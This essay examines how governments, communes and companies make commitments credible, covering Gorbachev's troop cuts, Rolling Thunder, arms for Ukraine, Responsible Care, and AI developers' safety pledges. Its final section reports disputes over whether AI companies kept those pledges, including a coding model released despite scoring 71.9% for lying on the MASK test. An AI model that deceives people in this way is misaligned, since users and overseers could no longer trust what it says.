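Exploiters in the border example wait if a larger prize is coming. A rising state is often in that position. It can expect to get away with more in ten years than today, so it has a reason to cooperate for now, whatever it wants in the long run.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is one reason why promises of restraint are harder to make believable than threats. Suppose half of rising states are content with the existing order and the other half are ambitious. While others can still punish them, 95 per cent of contented states and 85 per cent of ambitious ones behave well. A rival that sees good behavior should therefore raise its estimate that the state is contented only from 50 to 53 per cent. Once the state is strong enough to do as it likes, only 20 per cent of ambitious ones still behave well, so seeing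 restraint then raises the rival's estimate to 84 per cent. By then, though, the rival has lost the chance to hold back a state that turns out to be ambitious.

China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s was hard to interpret because a contented China would have cooperated, but so would an ambitious China that wanted to avoid interrupting its economic growth. A rising state's threats do not have this ambiguity, because a state that is already willing to fight will probably be more willing once it is stronger.

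As with the vow in the province example, a resolved government gives up almost nothing by making a strong public threat, so Yoder agrees with Fearon that a limited threat conveys weakness. In contrast, a government that wants to show peaceful intentions usually has to give something up even if it is sincere. If it cuts its army, for example, it becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to everyone else. Sincere governments may therefore offer only small concessions, which insincere ones can copy without giving up much.

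A leader can try to avoid this by promising restraint in public and relying on voters to punish a broken promise. However, Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. Voters who distrust a rival may even be pleased when their government stops cooperating with it.

Observers also have to work out which goal a step serves. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany claimed that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans, implying that each demand was close to its last. In the late nineteenth century, by contrast, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere. Britain would have been wrong to treat those quarrels as the start of a wider challenge, because once the United States had got its way there, the two countries' remaining goals were largely compatible.

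Reassurance remains possible in Yoder's account. He suggests that a declining state could apply limited containment to a rising one however well it behaves, which would reduce what an ambitious state gains by pretending to be contented. If only 40 per cent of ambitious states then behaved well, instead of 85 per cent, good behavior would raise the declining state's estimate of the chance that the rising state is contented from 50 to 70 per cent. But the policy also punishes contented states.

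### Osgood's plan

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust between the superpowers, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. As Common Dreams (2022) summarises it, one side announces a small conciliatory step in advance and carries it out without waiting for an agreement. If the other side responds in kind, the steps get larger.

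Osgood wanted the steps to vary in place and subject, from scientific exchanges to disarmament, and to surprise the other side when the government announced them. The risk of each step was supposed to depend on how much the other side had reciprocated. As in Watson's partnerships, early steps are small enough that the side taking them can survive a betrayal, and later ones depend on how the partner has behaved.

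The two superpowers exchanged steps of this kind in June 1963. In a speech on the 10th, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Diplomat (2014) recounts what followed. The Soviet Union stopped jamming an American broadcast of the speech, and on the 11th it dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen. The United States then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. On the 20th the Soviet Union agreed to a direct communications link that Washington had proposed the year before.

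A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed that August. The exchange fits Osgood's plan, but the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had badly frightened both governments, and they might have reached a treaty anyway. Most of the early steps also required so little sacrifice that an insincere government could have taken them. Their main value may have been to let each side see early whether the other would respond.

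### Half a million Soviet soldiers

Mikhail Gorbachev took a much larger step on 7 December 1988, when he told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever happened in arms negotiations. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991 and disband them, according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). According to an American intelligence estimate published by the CIA, the 500,000 included 240,000 troops from west of the Urals and 50,000 from Central Europe.

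American analysts had not expected this. Two weeks earlier, they had predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO (Savranskaya and Blanton, *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, 2008). They allowed for some unilateral steps "for political effect", but warned that the Soviets might present a reorganisation of their forces as a reduction. On the morning of the speech, a senior CIA analyst called the story of very large cuts plausible but "totally unfounded", though he would rule nothing out, according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Task Force* (1988).

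The cut was far larger than most American officials expected, but it was only about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, and observers disagreed about which comparison mattered. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called it the most significant step since the alliance was founded. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat units or construction workers, and noted that a shortage of recruits already made such a large army hard to maintain.

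This last objection was the most serious, because a cut that the Soviet Union had to make anyway would be weak evidence of its intentions. Soviet records partly support the objection, since Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military. But Savranskaya and Blanton show that his advisers first planned for mutual cuts, and that he decided in late October to act alone, after the United States had not responded to earlier offers. Economic pressure better explains why he wanted a smaller army than why he gave up the chance to get something in return.

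Gorbachev made his troop cuts harder to interpret by keeping the full military budget secret, because he feared that publishing it would ruin his new foreign policy. Observers could count the soldiers he removed but could not tell what share of the total military effort he had given up.

The incoming Bush administration was cautious. The president-elect said he would need a little time to review the issues, and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* states that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's after the cuts, and an introduction to the document says that some officials suspected a scheme to divide the allies. They had some reason to worry about the allies, since documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show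 that senior Italian officials complained that a shrinking Soviet threat would make it harder to maintain defence spending.

Savranskaya and Blanton argue that this caution wasted at least a year in which the two sides could have cut their arsenals much further. Their evidence shows that Gorbachev was ready to move quickly, but not that Washington should have known this in December 1988, when the Soviet Union had only announced the cuts. By April 1990, American intelligence had watched many of them happen. The introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* (1990) says that the unilateral cuts had fundamentally degraded Soviet military strength.

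By then, American minds had also changed because the Soviet Union had left Afghanistan, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Soviet politics had become more open. One line of research finds that American leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending more because they saw liberal ideas and institutions taking hold inside the Soviet Union than because they saw it cut its forces. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that Gorbachev used Osgood's strategy and that it helped end the military confrontation, but adds that the Cold War was about more than the military balance.

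Another explanation, from the dissertation *Getting Your Message Across*, is that American policymakers believed Soviet reassurances when the leaders making them risked their own political position. Gorbachev took this risk when he announced troop cuts in 1988. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect opposition from the armed forces, and anger over the cuts contributed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991. If the argument is right, the political risk to Gorbachev did more to make his announcement believable than the number of soldiers cut.

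### Bombing North Vietnam by degrees

In coercion, a government has a different reason to start small. Schelling argued that the power to hurt works best when a government holds it in reserve, because an enemy gives way to avoid future damage. If the government destroys everything at once, it can no longer threaten further damage.

American officials reasoned this way when they planned the bombing of North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured a rapid campaign against 94 targets, but President Johnson chose to increase the pressure gradually. The bombing, called Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 in the southern part of North Vietnam and spread north, reaching oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong in the summer of 1966. Johnson paused it several times to see whether North Vietnam would negotiate. He ended it in November 1968 without having stopped the North's war in the South.

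Critics such as Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued that the gradual approach suggested Washington lacked the will to win. It also gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build air defences with Soviet help. North Vietnam's missiles shot down their first American aircraft in July 1965.

Other analysts think a faster campaign would have failed too. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that the communists were mostly fighting a guerrilla war, which needed few supplies, so bombing the North could do little to stop it. In 1966 Jason, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

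The outcome cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a sudden campaign would do 12 units of damage, but the same campaign in stages would do only 8 because the target has time to prepare.

| What giving in would cost the target | Sudden campaign (12) | Staged campaign (8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Target gives in | Target gives in |
| 10 | Target gives in | Target holds out |
| 20 | Target holds out | Target holds out |

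North Vietnam belongs in the middle row according to Sharp's argument and in the bottom row according to Pape's. In both rows, the target holds out against a staged campaign even if it is certain that every stage will follow, so its resistance doesn't show that it thought the sender was weak.

If North Vietnam thought the first raids were the limit of American effort, it was wrong, because the United States had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam by 1968. North Vietnam still did not give way, which suggests that it valued its goal very highly or expected to outlast whatever the Americans did. Sechser noted that North Vietnam accepted almost the same terms before the intense raids of December 1972 as after them, although supporters of rapid bombing often cite those raids as evidence.

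Johnson also had reason to hold back because he feared that China would intervene, as it had in Korea. A sudden campaign might have brought in a much stronger enemy, so even a president determined to win could have preferred to go slowly and watch how China reacted.

### Arms for Ukraine

The same argument arose again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States sent portable missiles first, then heavy artillery that spring and HIMARS rocket launchers in the summer. It promised Patriot air defence missiles in December and Abrams tanks in January 2023. It agreed to support training on F-16 fighters that May, and the first jets reached Ukraine in 2024. Ukraine first used American ATACMS missiles in October 2023, but the United States did not let it fire them into Russia until November 2024.

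Critics argue that Russia took each delay as evidence that its threats of escalation were working. Russia also had time to adapt. It moved ammunition depots farther from the front after HIMARS arrived, and spent the winter of 2022–23 fortifying southern Ukraine while Western governments were still debating whether to send tanks. Some weapons might have achieved more if they had arrived together and before Russia expected them.

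Defenders of the gradual approach say it kept support flowing without starting a war between Russia and NATO. American officials worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, and small steps let them see how Moscow reacted before going further. They also said stocks were limited and Ukrainian crews needed training.

Russia did not attack NATO in response to the deliveries or use a nuclear weapon. This fits equally well with the view that the small steps kept it from overreacting and the view that it would have tolerated faster ones. The public record cannot settle the question because it cannot show how Russian leaders would have responded to a large delivery in 2022.

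The deliveries also mixed coercion with reassurance. As Yoder points out, a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the threatened harm by giving way. The United States wanted Russia to believe that it would keep helping Ukraine defend itself but was not preparing to attack Russia. A large delivery might have strengthened the first message but weakened the second.

In January 2023 President Biden answered "no" when a reporter asked whether he would send F-16s to Ukraine, and less than four months later he supported training Ukrainian pilots to fly them. After several such reversals, a refusal looked temporary to observers. This made Western support seem more likely to grow, but Russia could also infer that it would probably have months to prepare for each new weapon.

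A government can also respond to a slow escalation by trying to de-escalate. In June 2022 the article in Common Dreams proposed Osgood's method of small concessions for Ukraine, as an alternative to the escalation it said had failed in Vietnam. Such concessions can reveal whether an opponent is willing to cooperate but, as in the border example, an opponent that expects a larger gain later has a reason to reciprocate for now.

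### When a sincere reformer has to overshoot

Starting small can be a mistake even for a sender that wants to be trusted. In *Promises, Promises* (1989), the economist Dani Rodrik made this argument about governments in developing countries that promise to open their economies. Investors cannot tell whether such a government believes in the reforms or is adopting them only to get foreign loans. A sincere government may therefore need to go further than it would otherwise choose, and further than an insincere one would.

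Suppose a government can win a loan worth 30 by cutting tariffs. An insincere government loses 1 for every point it cuts, so it is willing to cut by up to 30 points. A sincere government would ideally cut by 20 points, and loses 0.5 for every point beyond that. If it cuts by 20, investors can't tell it from an insincere one. It loses 5.5 if it cuts by 31, but this shows investors that it is sincere.

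In the border example, an exploiter who waited for the second stage had to give up a gain in the first. An insincere reformer, by contrast, gets the whole loan after its first step, so a small step brings it everything it wants while giving up little. If the lender paid in instalments as the reforms went ahead, the government could start with a smaller step.

A tariff cut can also go too far. If it closes too many factories, it could make the government's promise harder to keep, the same danger Masson and Drazen described in harsh currency defences. The sincere reformer has to cut enough to stand out, but not so much that investors expect the next government to reverse the cut.

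### What makes the next step believable

A published schedule helps observers because they can learn more from a state's failure to act. Suppose half of the states that might begin a withdrawal intend to finish it, and the other half will stop when they can. All of the finishers take the first step, and so do 60 per cent of the stoppers, for the good publicity. If the second step has a date, 90 per cent of the finishers and 20 per cent of the stoppers that took the first step meet it. If it has no date, only 40 per cent and 10 per cent have taken it by the same time. Among the states that have not taken the second step by then, about 17 per cent are finishers if there was a date, compared with about 53 per cent if there was not.

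| What an observer has seen | Belief that the state will finish |
|---|---|
| First step | 63% |
| Second step, on the published date | 88% |
| Published date passes with no second step | 17% |
| No published date, and no second step yet | 53% |

If no date is set, a government that stops after the first step can keep saying that the second is coming, and observers have little evidence against it. Gorbachev was under no formal obligation to carry out his cuts, but he had given a number and a deadline. A government that missed such a deadline would have looked worse than one that had never set it. Like instalment costs, the later stages of a plan persuade observers only if the sender seems likely to follow through.

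Steps that are hard to reverse persuade more than larger steps that a government could undo in a day. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The United States declined, and in February 1987 the Soviet Union resumed testing. Disbanding a tank division is harder to undo, because the army would have to find the men, officers and equipment again. But a government would also struggle to reverse such a step if its partner cheated, which is a reason to keep early steps small.

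A plan can also make the next step depend on an event instead of a date. This works best if everyone can see the event and the sender does not control it. Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests met this standard, because other countries could detect a test without American help. A promise to go further "when conditions allow" does not meet it, because the sender decides whether they do. The same standard separates strong from weak conditional pledges by AI developers.

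Schedules are less useful for threats. If the United States had published the dates on which each weapon would reach Ukraine, Russia could have planned its defences around them. An automatic trigger for escalation could also force a government into a war it no longer wanted, which is the danger Reiter describes. A government making a threat can instead prepare the next step openly, for example by training crews before deciding whether to send the aircraft. This shows the opponent that the larger step is possible without revealing its timing.

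## Evidence from religious communes and industry pledges

Communes and companies let us compare what different groups did after making different commitments, which Gorbachev's single announcement of troop cuts does not. Dozens of American communes demanded sacrifices of different sizes from their members, and historians know how long the communes lasted. More than a hundred chemical companies pledged to run their plants more responsibly, and a government register shows how much they polluted afterwards. These records show what happened after real sacrifices, while the survey experiments on threats recorded what people believed about an imaginary country.

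### Why a group might demand pointless sacrifices

A commune depends on its members' work and shares what they produce, so someone who works little can live as well as everyone else. Laziness is hard to prove and therefore hard to punish. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that strange rules can help with this problem. He modelled a religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation, and showed that even rational members may be better off if the club makes them give up harmless pleasures or behave in ways that outsiders find bizarre.

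Rules such as bans on drinking or dancing in town discourage people who want the benefits of membership but care little for the group. They also leave the remaining members more evenings free for the community.

An invented example shows how the first effect depends on the size of the sacrifice. Suppose equal numbers of committed and half-hearted people could join a commune. Committed members choose to work 10 hours a week and half-hearted ones 2. Each member's benefit is the average number of hours worked, multiplied by 2 for a committed member and by 0.5 for a half-hearted one. The rules impose the same burden on everyone, and people join if their benefit exceeds it.

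| Burden of the rules | Share of members who are half-hearted | Average hours worked | Committed member's benefit minus the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 25% | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 0% | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

A burden of 2 is worse for committed members than no burden, because they bear it and it drives nobody away. A burden of 4 drives away some half-hearted members, but the improvement only offsets the committed members' sacrifice. Above 5, no half-hearted person wants to join, so any further burden is wasted.

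Half-measures such as mild rules fail in communes because they don't change who joins. They don't make anyone think less of the commune, which is how half-measures fail in Fearon's conjecture.

*Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* tested the argument in a laboratory. Participants could join groups in which the money they kept for themselves earned a lower return, which made selfishness less profitable without directly helping the group. People who preferred to live off others' contributions tended to avoid these groups, and those who joined contributed more. According to an account of the experiment published by Oxford University Press (2013), the laboratory was useful because the participants had no shared ideology, whereas members of real sects attribute their customs to tradition or hidden truths and critics attribute them to indoctrination.

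### Eighty-three communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) looked for the same effect in 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They searched historical records for what each commune required or prohibited. Some communes banned coffee, alcohol, tobacco or meat. Others made members hand over their property, dress plainly, avoid outsiders or give up sex. Sosis and Bressler counted these rules for each commune and compared the total with how long the commune survived.

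Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements on their members as secular ones on average, and the more a religious commune demanded, the longer it tended to last. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no difference to how long they lasted. Counting requirements is a rough way to measure sacrifice, because a ban on coffee counts as much as lifelong celibacy.

One possible reason that sacrifice helps only religious communes is that believers find it easier. Someone who thinks God forbids meat does not expect the ban to have a practical benefit, whereas a secular member may conclude that it achieves nothing. *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, named after a Christian sect that farms communally, uses a graphical model to examine how people come to bear the short-term costs of ritual, and how costly a ritual must be to keep free riders out. If belief makes a rule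 easier to bear, the rule separates believers from sceptics, just as education separated the workers in Spence's model. A secular rule that everyone finds equally tiresome does not separate people in this way.

The secular communes may also have demanded too little. In the example, burdens between 0 and 2 don't improve the membership, so a researcher who studied only communes in that range would conclude that sacrifice doesn't work. Telling these explanations apart would require a fair number of secular communes as strict as the religious ones.

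### Do strict groups last, or do lasting groups become strict?

A commune's success could also cause its demands. Members of a thriving commune have more to lose by leaving, so its leaders can demand more of them. Even if demands had no effect on survival, old communes might have more of them because they had more time to make rules. If every commune added one rule per decade, a commune that lasted 40 years would end with four rules, and one that lasted 10 years would end with a single rule. Long-lived communes probably also left better records, which would make their rules easier to find.

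Research on modern communes makes this worry more serious. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 American communes from 1995. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival after they controlled for other differences. Communes did better if they had more members, owned their land and had already lasted a long time. Those advantages would probably also make it easier to impose strict rules, so a study of strictness has to rule out that they, rather than the rules, explain survival.

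However, strong groups are not always strict. Dilmaghani (2017), in *Revisiting sacrifice and stigma*, tries to explain why some churches become more lenient, and notes that these are generally the older and larger ones. If groups demanded as much as they could get away with, one would expect the opposite. The pattern also suggests that a church that relaxes its rules is not necessarily in trouble.

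The laboratory experiment shows that sacrifice can improve cooperation, but it does not measure how much sacrifice improved cooperation in nineteenth-century communes. A stronger historical test would count only the rules each commune had at its founding and check whether they predicted its survival.

### Gifts between partners who might leave

People in a commune have to worry about who will stay as well as who will work. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, modelled two partners who each decide whether to stay in a joint project or leave. Each partner places a value on the project that only that partner knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both stay, each gets that value. A partner who leaves gets a fixed amount from doing something else, and one who stays alone gets nothing.

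Doubt about whether the other side will stay can end a partnership that both sides want. Suppose the project is worth at most 1 to each partner and walking away is worth 0.3. A partner who values the project at less than 0.3 will leave, so there is at most a 70 per cent chance that the other side stays. Staying then makes sense only for a partner who values the project above 0.43, since 70 per cent of 0.43 is about 0.3. But that lowers the chance of the other side staying to 57 per cent, which raises the necessary value to 0.53. The same reasoning raises it to 0.63, then 0.81, and then above 1, at which point nobody stays. In Quillien's model, this always happens when walking away is worth more than a quarter of the project's highest possible value.

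Partners can prevent the collapse by first giving each other gifts. A gift suggests that the giver is willing to stay, because a partner who has already decided to leave gains nothing by persuading the other to stay and would waste even a small expense. Quillien found that a gift can have two stable meanings: "I will stay if you also send a gift" or "I will stay whatever you do".

Suppose a gift costs 0.05 and walking away is still worth 0.3. By Quillien's formulas, if gifts are conditional promises, everyone who values the project above 0.38 sends one, and about 38 per cent of pairs stay together. If gifts are unconditional promises, only those who value the project above 0.67 send one, because the sender may be left alone. A partner who receives such a gift can safely stay if they value the project above 0.3, so about 35 per cent of pairs stay together.

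If the gift costs 0.15 instead, only the unconditional meaning is stable. Quillien also simulated populations whose strategies evolved over many generations. Again, cheap gifts usually came to signal conditional commitment and expensive ones unconditional commitment. In this model, a small sacrifice therefore signals a promise that depends on what the other side does, rather than a weaker version of the unconditional promise.

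Agents in the simulations could also send a gift that cost nothing. When walking away was worth more than a quarter of the highest value, agents very rarely stayed after receiving only a free gift. But no agent could choose between a small costly gift and a large one, so the simulations do not show how a partner would react to someone who could have given more.

### The chemical industry's pledge

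In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to join.

Members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, and a company could make progress by using less office paper. Each year the chief executive signed the company's self-assessment of its progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for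 ignoring the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

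The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry, and they were more likely to operate in dirty branches. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which gave them more reason to care about the industry's reputation.

After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. With that control, the estimate depended entirely on companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

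The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it, in which case it changed non-members more than members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the comparison with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined by using differences in the pressure on a company's other plants. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. On average, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee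 by 7 to 9 per cent, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress.

### Why dirty companies joined

Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that Responsible Care imposed few costs and had no means of enforcement. A program with these weaknesses can demand too little of its members and also attract the wrong ones. A company with high emissions has more reason to fear lawsuits, inspections and protests, so it benefits more from appearing responsible.

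Suppose the protection a pledge brings is worth 1 to a clean company and 4 to a dirty one. The pledge could require paperwork, which burdens both equally, or low emissions that inspectors verify, which the clean company has almost achieved already.

| What the pledge demands | Cost to a clean company | Cost to a dirty company | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little paperwork | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
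| A lot of paperwork | 2 | 2 | Only the dirty company |
| Low emissions | 0.5 | 6 | Only the clean company |

Making an industry pledge's paperwork more burdensome drives away clean companies first and makes the membership worse, because companies with something to hide gain most from joining. In the commune, by contrast, a higher burden that fell equally on everyone drove away the half-hearted, because they gained least from membership. Requiring low emissions avoids the pledge's problem because the requirement is harder for polluting companies to meet, just as education is harder for less able workers in Spence's job market model.

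Responsible Care included not only dirty companies but also companies such as DuPont, which had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they had good reason to join even if others did little. If only dirty companies had joined, people would eventually have learned to distrust members. King and Lenox argue that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike when they would otherwise have responded to public pressure in different, more revealing ways.

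There is less evidence that the problem grew over time. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. They also note that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported emissions more carefully.

### Audits without penalties

Citing a federal government report, King writes in his article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

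*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to test whether third-party certification reduced members' emissions relative to those of other companies. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

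An audit can enforce only what the pledge requires. A company that has promised to have a plan for reducing waste can pass its audit without reducing waste. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, this does not show that the programme caused the reduction.

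The chemical studies cannot show what real penalties would have achieved, because the programme hardly used any. King and Lenox compare it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to oversee themselves. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. One detailed study credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But it had fewer companies to supervise, and they competed less, so the threat of punishment may not be the only reason it did better.

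### Is half the truth worse than silence?

A company that advertises its clean plants but keeps quiet about its dirty ones is *greenwashing*, or presenting itself as more environmentally responsible than it is. This partial disclosure could make people more suspicious than silence would, for the reason Fearon gave about half-hearted signals.

Suppose half of the companies with two plants are clean at both, and the other half are clean at only one. Of the fully clean companies, 70 per cent publish figures for both plants, 10 per cent for one and 20 per cent for neither. Of the others, 5 per cent publish both figures, 55 per cent publish only the good one and 40 per cent publish neither. Someone who knows these rates and sees a single good figure should put the chance that the company is fully clean at 15 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if it had published nothing. Someone who mistakes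 the single figure for the company's complete record would put the chance at 93 per cent. Publishing one good figure can therefore damage a company's reputation with a regulator who knows a figure is missing and improve it with a customer who doesn't.

The studies of Responsible Care measured emissions and accidents rather than what anyone believed about the companies, so they do not test this prediction directly. But they show that members were, on average, dirtier than companies that had not pledged, and an observer who knew this could reasonably have treated membership as a bad sign.

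The companies' own behavior suggests that few observers thought worse of a dirty company for signing the pledge. If many had, dirty companies would have had a reason to leave, and King and Lenox saw no sign that they did. This is weak evidence, because a company that gave up the pledge would also have lost its place in the trade association, which lobbied for it in Washington.

### Joining a group and resisting an opponent

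Communes and chemical companies both show that a modest sacrifice may reveal little about later conduct, but neither cleanly tests what happens when someone makes a partial sacrifice and could have made a fuller one. A commune sets its own requirements, and people who won't meet them don't become members. We can therefore use the historical data to compare strict communes with lenient ones, but not devoted members with members who gave half as much. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's pledge, let companies choose how much to do but gave them all the same label, so the public couldn't easily tell a serious effort from a token one.

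The communes are also a poor guide to threats, because the incentives to deceive are different. In Quillien's model, someone who intends to leave gains nothing from being believed, so a small gift is enough to show sincerity. A government that bluffs over a province gets what it wants as soon as the challenger backs down, so it will sacrifice much more to make the bluff convincing.

Members of a commune also see one another every day, and they benefit from judging one another accurately. An opponent may see a government's resolve tested only once in a generation and, like the challenger in the province example, may have a motive to dismiss small steps.

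Industry pledges, including the voluntary commitments of AI developers, are closer to threats in this respect, because a company that persuades regulators to leave it alone benefits whether or not it later keeps its word.

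## What AI developers' safety pledges reveal

Companies that build advanced AI have published promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. In most of these promises, the company commits to adding certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to stopping if it can't add them in time. A company that stops could lose its place in the market, and outsiders want to know whether it would accept that loss.

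Anthropic published the first of these documents in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet kept their promise to publish one.

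Nine of the twelve policies give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Meta, for instance, promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk if the company could not reduce that risk. All twelve companies also describe how they may update their policies, so each can change what it has promised.

### What a pledge costs to make, keep and break

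CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. A public promise to test models ties a company's hands. Building test facilities is a sunk cost, and checking AI systems year after year is an instalment cost. Research that makes models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because the company may later recover what it spent.

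In one of CSET's examples, Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. CSET took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid a careless race, and classed it as an instalment cost.

The report came out in October 2023, before most companies had a safety policy. The table below applies its approach to the main pledges in those policies, but the classification is not CSET's.

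| Pledge | Cost of making it | Cost of keeping it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt if safeguards fall short | Almost none | Possibly the company's lead over its rivals | Lost trust, if outsiders can tell |
| Keep existing safeguards running | The money already spent on building them | Computing, staff and some frustrated customers | Lost trust, and a greater risk of misuse |
| Publish regular risk reports | Almost none | Staff time and awkward findings | A missed date that anyone can see |
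| Reach a safety goal by a certain date | Almost none | Research effort | Embarrassment, if the company admits it failed |
| Match a rival's safety measures | Almost none | Depends on the rival | Little, since outsiders seldom know what either company does |

The promise to halt is the most dramatic pledge, but it is so easy to make that a company without the resolve to keep it would make it too. It can bind a company only if breaking it would hurt about as much as keeping it, and keeping it could hurt a great deal. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a leading model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay uses up some of that time.

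The legal penalty for breaking a safety pledge is small for a large developer. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that fines are capped at $1 million per violation. In early 2026 Anthropic was reportedly earning nearly $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine for a violation was less than half an hour's revenue. The other penalty is damage to the company's reputation, which depends on whether outsiders agree that it broke its word.

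### When companies disagree that they broke a promise

Gallagher describes several cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations.

| Company | Its promise | What the Midas Project found | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour if a model reached "High" capability in cybersecurity | In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached that level, and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods |
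| Google | To evaluate a model again after a material increase in performance | The same month it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and published no new risk evaluation | Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already evaluated, and further tests had shown it was safe |
| xAI | Not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing this rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |

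None of the three companies admitted breaking a promise. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought OpenAI's wording was clear, but no independent body existed to settle the question. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it.

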